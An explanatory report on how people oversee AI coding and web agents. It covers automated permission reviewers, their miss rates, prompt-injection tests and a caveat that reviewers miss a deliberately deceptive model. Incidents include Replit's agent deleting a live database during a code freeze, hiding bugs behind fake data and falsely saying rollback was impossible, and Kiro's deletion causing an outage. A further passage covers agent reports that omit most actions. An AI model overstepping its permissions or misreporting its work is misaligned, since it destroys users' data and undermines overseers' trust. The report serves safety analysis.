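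OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and actions the sandbox permits run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when Codex needs to do something the sandbox doesn't permit, such as reach a blocked website, a second agent decides in place of the user. According to OpenAI, this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

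Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

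| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, most edits inside the project, permitted commands | Whatever the sandbox and its rules allow |
| Agent's explanations | Withheld | Visible messages shown, hidden reasoning withheld |
| Results from tools | Withheld | Shown |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts return | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn, then Codex stops |
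| Overriding a refusal | Possible for most actions | One retry, which the reviewer can refuse again |

OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests that the company's own users had approved. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks requests that users would allow, but this measure counts every user approval as correct. Trębacz and colleagues list users who approve without understanding the consequences as a reason to replace manual approval, so some of the approvals that the reviewer matched may have been mistakes.

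OpenAI used artificial cases to measure how often the reviewer missed dangerous actions, because such actions are rare in its real traffic. The reviewer missed 9.7 percent of overreaching actions. It missed 0.7 percent of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but 9.8 percent once the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues often agreed with the reviewer's assessment that the cases it let through were not serious.

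They also caution that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

### Changes and outside tests in August 2026

By August 2026, Anthropic had given its reviewer stricter rules and more information. The reviewer must now never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

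Some of these changes followed a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the changes, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The reviewer also improved on the attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

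Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without any reviewer, so the test shows little about what the reviewer added.

The Codex results are more informative on that point. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded in 19 percent of attempts when Codex had full access to the computer and in 5.8 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.8 percent may have been out of date.

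### Requests that leave the limits unclear

Automated reviewers do much worse when the user's request does not make clear what the agent may touch. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks of this kind, such as cancelling old jobs on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through about 81 percent of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. Among the actions the reviewer itself judged, it missed 70 percent of the bad ones and blocked 32 percent of the legitimate ones.

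Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the product since. The reviewer now runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and edits to some sensitive files inside the project require review. The published list of blocked actions now includes commands on a shared system that affect more than what the user named.

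In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54 percent), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80 percent) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93 percent). None of the three reviewers blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than legitimate ones.

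The 54 percent is weak evidence that Claude Code's reviewer has improved since April. With only 24 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 72 percent. The reviewer was also inconsistent when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, missing 10 in one run and 16 in another. The agent may have improved more than the reviewer. The reviewer received 91 bad actions in April and 24 in November, although the two teams counted actions slightly differently.

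Yang and colleagues trace most of the misses to rules left out of the requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request omits this limit. Of the 143 bad actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A person who knew only what the reviewer knew might well have approved them too.

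The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 percent and its false-alarm rate from 42 to 2 percent. Codex's miss rate fell from 92 percent to between 20 and 26 percent.

Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more bad actions with a stronger reviewer. Claude Code missed one bad action instead of ten with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused every request for a reasoned judgement. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In another set of tasks, Claude Code with this reviewer blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

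Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of showing the reviewer tool results, which Anthropic withholds. In a common test with nine models, showing the results did not reduce misses when the limits were unclear. When the request stated the limits, showing them cut misses from 9 to 2 percent, because the reviewer could look up who owned a particular job. Yang and colleagues did not test whether hostile text in the results could mislead the reviewer, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding them.

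Stating the limits also kept the agents from attempting actions outside them when all three repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence. The share of tasks that Claude Code completed correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent. Writing one sentence at the start takes much less attention than answering prompts throughout a session. However, the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user has to think of the relevant limits in advance and may leave one out.

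The miss rates for auto mode differ widely between tests:

| What auto mode had to stop | Number of cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | Not published | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, unclear limits | 142 | 81% |
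| Yang and colleagues, unclear limits | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, the same actions with limits stated | 24 | 8% |

A company should therefore find the row closest to its own work. If its staff give vague instructions for work on shared systems, the 11 percent from the tester study is far too optimistic.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

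These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage.

People also chose which mode to use. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand would have used manual approval where a mistake could do the most damage. That alone could make auto mode look safer. Assigning similar tasks to the two modes at random would avoid this problem. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but adds little to the evidence from the tester study.

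### What people still have to do

Somebody must specify what the company trusts, because by default the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the code repositories connected to it. It may therefore refuse a routine upload to the company's own storage. An administrator can describe trusted services and sensitive data in ordinary language. An administrator who replaces the standard list of blocked actions instead of adding to it removes the standard ban on force pushes. Individual developers can add exceptions that override some of the company's rules, so the company has to put absolute bans in the permission system, which developers cannot override.

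People also need to read the refused actions to tell whether the reviewer is blocking dangerous actions or harmless ones. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10 percent of sessions included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is effective. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, sessions with 26 harmless actions each would produce that figure even if no action were dangerous.

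When Claude Code resumes asking for approval, the user may have been away for hours. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The user is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, who was called in by an alarm. Claude Code partly allows for an absent user. If a command would delete something like the user's entire home folder, it asks in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

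People still review high-stakes work at the companies Vorwerck describes. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode before changing live cloud systems and checks each action by hand. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers, so their caution may not be typical.

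Longer runs also produce more finished work to check. One overnight run at Nuro had produced three proposed code changes by morning. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more such changes, though they may have been more productive before they adopted it.

### The spread to other products

By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code on every plan, including sessions that companies run through cloud providers. Manual approval is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, and for automated scripts unless the developer chooses otherwise.

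In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for individual and Team customers. According to Anthropic's help pages, "Automatically approve" is now the default in the browser side panel of Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Cowork's built-in browser also checks actions against the user's request, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. OpenAI describes Auto-review as a feature that users turn on, although it already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company by April.

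Anthropic's August figures cover only Claude Code, so they do not show how often the reviewer misses a bad action in an office app. Mistakes in office apps may also be harder to undo. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but a user cannot take back a confidential email that an agent has sent to the wrong client.

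## A deleted database at Replit: limits enforced by the system

Permission prompts and automated reviewers both check actions that the agent is able to take. A platform can also make an action impossible, so that nobody has to check it. Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs apps from descriptions in ordinary language, took steps toward this after the agent deleted a customer's live data in July 2025.

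The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app for the community without a developer, a practice known as vibe coding.

### What happened in July 2025

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, and then found that it had deleted his database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

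Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots that include an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes during the freeze. The Register also quotes Lemkin on eleven such warnings, but right after describing a different fault, a database of 4,000 invented people, so it is unclear what the warnings forbade.

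When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when database queries came back empty. This account is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be unreliable.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. Lemkin tried it anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

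The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that he never published his full prompts, that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project, and that Replit's quick-start guide already explained rollback. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot check whether a later request made the freeze instruction unclear. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

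### Who held each safeguard

The freeze was Lemkin's own safeguard, and it consisted of text that the model had to follow. Nothing in the platform enforced it.

His attention could not make up for the lack of a limit enforced by the system. According to a Fast Company report quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code and came back later to find the database erased.

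The platform could have kept the agent away from live data, but it used one database for both development and the live app. SaaStr partly accepts the blame, saying it never imagined they would share one. The platform's rollback feature did work as a safeguard, but it nearly failed too, because Lemkin relied on the agent to tell him what the platform could do, and the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

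### What Replit changed

Masad announced the main changes within days. Each took over some work that had fallen to the user:

| Change | Human task it removed or made cheaper | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Watching for any command that might alter live data | Approve changes to the live database's structure |
| Planning-only mode | Repeating "don't change anything" and checking that the agent complied | State the limit in words again, since Replit dropped the mode |
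| Easier restoration | Rebuilding lost data by hand | Notice the damage in time and choose a restore point |
| Agent access to Replit's documentation | Looking up recovery options in an emergency | Check the agent's answer |

Separating the development and production databases was the strongest change. The separation was in beta within days, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now states that its agent cannot modify the production database. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, reach production only when the user publishes the app. At that point Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. The user therefore checks the changes once instead of watching the agent constantly, but a careless answer can still delete data. For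 example, if the user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename, Replit drops the column's data.

Under Replit's previous database system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy and their published versions could all share one database. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after the incident.

Replit's release notes for *September 5, 2025* introduced a planning-only mode, called Plan mode, and the *Plan Mode* documentation promised planning without changes to code or data. But until a fix listed in the release notes for *April 3, 2026*, Replit "silently ignored" the switch if a user turned it on in the middle of a conversation. A user who wanted to stop all changes could therefore believe that the agent was unable to make any, and stop watching it. Replit has since retired the switch, and its current documentation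 tells users to "say explicitly when you want a plan without changes". Users therefore rely on the agent to follow an instruction, roughly as Lemkin did in July 2025, although an agent that ignores the instruction can no longer reach the live database.

### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

An instruction has to work every time it applies. Suppose an agent obeys a prohibition 99.9 percent of the time and meets 1,000 occasions on which it could break it. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

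1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent.

Even at 99.99 percent obedience, the chance of at least one lapse in a thousand actions is almost 10 percent. Real lapses probably cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why an eleventh warning adds so little. An automated reviewer has a milder form of the same weakness, because it also has to be right every time. If the agent has no permission to write to the database, its attempts to do so will fail no matter how many it makes.

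It follows that an agent should have only the access its task requires, which is the principle of least privilege. In February 2026, Replit gave its agent read-only access to production data (release notes for *February 13, 2026*), so that it could investigate a fault in the live app without being able to make it worse. Even with read-only access, an agent that can see customer records might disclose them.

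Permissions also can't be set to block only the deletions a user would regret, so Replit blocks the ones the user wants too, and a user who wants to correct a live record has to switch on editing and do it by hand. Replit's rule protects only the production database that Replit manages. If a user has connected another company's database and stored its password in the project, somebody has to limit that connection separately.

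### Sandboxes and the prompts they save

A sandbox applies the same idea to everything an agent does on a computer. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a shell command can reach. Commands that stay within these limits can then run without a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use.

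The figure counts interruptions, not accidents, and it comes from the company's own staff. The reduction is still large, and it leaves the boundary in place, whereas a tired developer who clicks "don't ask again" removes the prompts without that protection. People may not read the remaining 16 more carefully, since Yan's participants did not become stricter when a model took over the routine decisions.

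According to Anthropic's account of building auto mode, the main drawback of a sandbox is that someone has to configure it for each new capability. If a project starts using a new package server, the command fails until a person allows access, and a person in a hurry may allow too much. Anthropic also warns that a sandbox doesn't eliminate risk. The one built into Claude Code covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, and any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes failures through routes that Anthropic had deliberately left open, which led the company to revise its designs. Singapore's framework also prefers fixed limits, but people have to maintain them.

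### How reversibility moves review to the end

A reviewer has to predict what an irreversible action will do before it happens. When an action is reversible, the reviewer can look at the result afterward, which is usually easier, and can check the results of fifty actions at once.

If checking an action in advance takes 30 seconds and undoing a mistake takes 30 minutes, checking 60 actions takes as long as undoing one mistake. When fewer than one action in 60 goes wrong, letting the agent work and repairing the damage takes less time than checking every action, provided that somebody examines the finished work anyway and that a mistake does no harm in the meantime. The second condition holds for a draft web page but not for a live online shop.

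Replit saves checkpoints of a project as the agent works, and a user can return to one with a click. Returning to a checkpoint never restores the production database, which has a separate history. Users can restore that database to any second in the past seven days by default, or in the past 28 days if they choose a longer window on some plans. The restore replaces everything in the live database. If a faulty update corrupts customer records at nine in the morning and the owner notices at five, going back to 8:59 also removes eight hours of new orders. The owner can look through the old data before deciding whether to restore it, but someone still has to notice the problem within the window.

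That was harder than it sounds in Lemkin's case, because when an agent fills gaps with invented records, the finished app appears to work and a quick look might not reveal the problem.

An undo feature also has to cover everything the agent changed. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, points out that after a few steps an agent's changes spread from the database tables to the wider computing environment. The group released two tools, StateFork and Waypoint, that save and restore that whole environment, but they cannot unsend emails.

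Backups must also be stored where the agent cannot delete them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder lifeof_jer describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one request to the hosting provider. Those backups might have protected the company from a failed disk, but not from an agent that had permission to delete them.

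### Amazon's response: a second person

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a comparable accident in December 2025 and responded by adding human review. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to Tech Brew (2026), citing the Financial Times, Kiro deleted and recreated part of its environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS told The Stack that this affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs.

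The Financial Times reported in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that staff treated the AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved in this outage and an earlier one did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon disputed that the agent's autonomy was to blame, saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access".

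A separate dispute concerns Amazon's retail business. In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI. The peer review at AWS is therefore the better-supported example.

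How much time human sign-off takes depends on where a company requires it. If ten engineers each make eight AI-assisted changes a day and a senior colleague spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 20 hours a day. If the same team instead needs sign-off only for production access, and makes four requests a day that take ten minutes each, the reviews take 40 minutes a day. Amazon's management had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so a rule covering every AI-assisted change would have required more and more review work as use grew.

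Amazon's own diagnosis points towards tighter permissions. If the engineer's role was too broad, a narrower one would have blocked the deletion without relying on anyone's attention. Peer review works only if the colleague asks the right question, and a colleague could approve a reasonable request for access without ever seeing the command an agent then uses to delete the environment.

Some jobs, however, require dangerous permissions. An agent that rebuilds live systems has to be able to delete parts of them, and a fixed limit can't distinguish sensible deletions from harmful ones. A second engineer who sees the actual plan might be able to. For work like this, it is probably better to set a narrow role by default and have a colleague review the specific change whenever someone needs more access.

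Replit's design comes close to that, since it blocks the agent and requires an approval at publishing. But Amazon can call on a second engineer, while many of Replit's customers work alone and, like Lemkin, without a developer. The person who approves a change to the live database is often the one who asked for it, and may not know what deleting a column does. Testing the app on a copy of the live data at least lets that person see what breaks before the app's users do.

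## Checking an agent's finished work: three user studies at Microsoft

Backups and test copies let people wait until an agent has finished before checking its work, but this helps only if they then notice its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by Microsoft researchers of how people do this checking with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

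### How Magentic-UI shares the work

Magentic-UI is a research prototype that browses websites, runs code and handles files inside a sandbox. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, people "should not have to constantly watch the agent". Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how the system involves them instead:

- Before the run, the agent proposes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept.
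- During the run, the user can take over the browser, for instance to enter card details, and then hand it back. The agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck.
- Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. For a click on a button, a language model decides whether to ask.
- After the run, the user gets an answer and a trace with the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

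Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of such help by having a second language model play the user. When this simulated user had a human-written plan for each task, the share of tasks completed rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent, although the agent asked for help on only 10 percent of tasks. The simulated user also supplied an answer whenever the agent gave none. The test shows how much a well-informed helper can add, but not whether a real user would notice a mistake.

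### What people missed with the original trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plans and try again, and the researchers counted how many completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

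In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The log recorded three items and the participant trusted the log, but the cart held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to a relevant section.

The aquarium task shows how a small error gets through. The family has two adults and children aged five and two, and plans four visits in a year:

saving = 4 × one day's tickets − annual passes

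Suppose, using invented prices, that an adult ticket costs $40, the five-year-old's costs $30, the toddler enters free and the passes cost $300. The family would save 4 × $110 − $300 = $140. If the agent cannot find the five-year-old's price and estimates it at $25, it reports 4 × $105 − $300 = $120. The plan is sound, the arithmetic is correct and $120 is a believable answer. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to notice that the five-year-old's price is a guess.

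In the study, the agent estimated the child's price in six attempts. Three participants noticed this, but none of them then got the right answer. The 10 wrong results therefore measure how the person and the agent performed together, not just the quality of the review.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents paid different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching. If residents paid $6 less per adult in the invented example, the true saving would be $92. The family could correct the assumption only if it learned that the agent had made one.

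Some participants noticed a problem but did not act on it. One realised that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result anyway. That can be a sensible way to save time when the answer may be off by $20, but the same habit would be expensive in a purchasing department.

### Three shorter displays

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with claims linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, ticked those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace stayed available beside each display.

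| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had errors that were easier to catch. Participants' written reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart, which shows little besides the process, had the worst results.

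The specification showed when the agent had failed to find something. One participant said that the other two displays conveyed confidence where there was none. But some people struggled to connect a list of requirements with what the agent had done. Participants opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, and this extra reading may account for part of the specification's better result.

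Participants guessed that doing such a task themselves would take seven to eight minutes. Checking the agent's work took nearly that long, and longer with the specification. Thinking aloud slowed them down, but even allowing for that, using the agent saved little time at best.

### The combined design

The third study tested a specification linked to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the new design. Half the answers were wrong.

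| | Original trace | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts follow from the published percentages and averages. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, but only because people accepted two more correct answers. The miss rate was 46 percent with either display.

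Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results (s) and shrinks it slightly to correct for a small sample:

g = (new average − old average) / s × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

Here df is the number of results minus two. For the 26 errors that people caught, the spread was about 62 seconds, so g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.968 = −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so the gain in speed was medium-sized. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, below the threshold for a small effect, and the effect on confidence in missed errors was 0.85, which is large.

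The rise in confidence removed a useful warning. With the original trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a company could have found many of the errors by asking a colleague to recheck every answer accepted with low confidence. With the new design, people were about equally sure of the right and wrong answers they accepted, so the same rule would have found few of the errors.

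### What samples of 12 can show

A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the time saved, it runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, meaning no effect. For confidence in missed errors, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

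The finding on accuracy is just as uncertain. With 24 wrong answers per display, the margin of error on the difference between the two catch rates is about 28 percentage points. The new design could improve or reduce accuracy by an amount that this study was too small to detect. Small studies are better for learning how people make mistakes than for measuring how often they do. These studies also provide little evidence about people outside a technology firm.

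A separate team found a similar pattern in *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026). They tested a display that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's filters still in place. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong town can correct the search on the page. Among 14 participants, the average time to reach a correct answer fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Accuracy rose from 75.0 to 82.1 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

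*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an agent's programming work, distinguishes perceived oversight from effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with the defect. Both new displays raised perceived oversight without clearly raising effective oversight.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

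If the agent's plan is to look up the prices, multiply by four and subtract, a user who reads only the plan can't tell whether the agent found the child's price or made it up. Reading the plan can show that it is a bad one, but many of the agent's errors came from carrying out a good plan incorrectly.

Other experiments suggest that explanations can make people too willing to accept an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with a model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that when people saw the model's reasoning, 41.9 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they saw a summary of the reasoning, the share was 43.6 percent. It was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer.

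Showing every detail creates the opposite problem, because readers have to search the full trace for the few steps that support the answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs by web agents and found that an average run had about 12 steps, only three of which contained evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, dead ends and failed attempts.

An agent's final report is a poor substitute for checking its work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed thousands of real coding sessions and found that the final report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Many of the omitted actions were probably trivial. However, the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so the many developers who read only the report get no extra detail when the work needs correcting.

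### What a list of requirements and assumptions changes

A flowchart prompts readers to ask whether they would have done the task the same way. A specification prompts narrower questions, such as whether the child's price came from the aquarium and whether the family lives in Washington. The source of the price can be checked with a screenshot, and the family can confirm where they live without opening the trace.

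The two lists also come from different stages of the work. The user and the agent can agree on requirements before the run, but most assumptions arise during it, when a website offers a choice that nobody foresaw. If the agent asked about each one, the user would be back to answering constant prompts. Listing the assumptions at the end lets the user review them all at once, though changing one may mean rerunning part of the task.

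The design's weakness is that the researchers based its ticks on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick, and the researchers suspect that rows of ticks added to the false confidence. They suggest that a separate automated judge could track the requirements, but it would also miss some errors. The list also could not show what had been left out. One participant could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

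### VArify: looking where the evidence disagrees

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, describe a system that helps food scientists look for conflicts between layers of evidence. The scientists put questions to a language model that draws on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "oat bran contains linoleic acid". Software extracted these facts from more than 155,000 scientific papers. An error can enter at three layers:

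- the answer may not match the facts that the system retrieved;
- the system may have retrieved the wrong facts;
- the database may misstate what the original paper reported.

In an earlier version with a chat window and tables, participants read the answer first and then looked for facts that matched it. VArify therefore starts with a summary of the evidence and a diagram of the linked facts, and shows the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm that they have checked the evidence.

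Six food scientists tried the system. One was surprised by how few foods it connected with heart disease, and found that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Correcting the term and running the question again produced much more evidence. The same scientist doubted a database entry that listed curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, as a component of blueberries. The source described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. An answer that repeated the entry would have matched the database, so only a comparison with the source could reveal the error.

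Lee and colleagues call this approach progressive verification. The user starts with an overview and opens the details only where something conflicts or seems doubtful. The user doesn't have to read everything, but must know enough to notice when something is wrong. If the system fails to retrieve a fact the user has never heard of, nothing looks wrong. A language model also writes the opening summary, so an omission there could lead the user to skip the part that needs checking. The delayed answer also caused some trouble because two of the six scientists sometimes overlooked the tick box.

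The study did not measure time or compare VArify with another display, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether it reduces the effort of checking or only shifts it. That probably depends on how thoroughly people checked before using it. Suppose the overview takes one minute and tracing each of 20 linked facts to its source takes three. Someone who traces only the two doubtful facts spends seven minutes, compared with an hour for checking all 20. But someone who used to read the answer for a minute and accept it now spends six minutes more, which is worthwhile only if they find errors they would have missed.

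## Supervising several coding agents: who coordinates the work

A developer who runs several coding agents has to divide the job, keep the pieces compatible and decide which agent to deal with next, as well as check what each one produces. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks, but their accounts show that much of this work arises even with one agent.

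### Overseeing one agent

Some of the developers put a lot of effort into controlling their agents in advance. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file describing the project for the agent, and called it "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings, and one used an agent that a different team had set up.

During joint planning, one developer writes the core of the solution by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly fails to address the main problem. Another learned not to hand over a whole project, because the agent would make an important technical decision, fail to retain it, and make a different one elsewhere hours later.

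The few people who monitored a run relied on rough signals, such as the run taking unusually long. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started doing things nobody had asked for.

How closely developers reviewed the agents' code afterwards depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Corrections added a lot of review work because an agent fixing one fault could change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again.

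### Shortcuts in review

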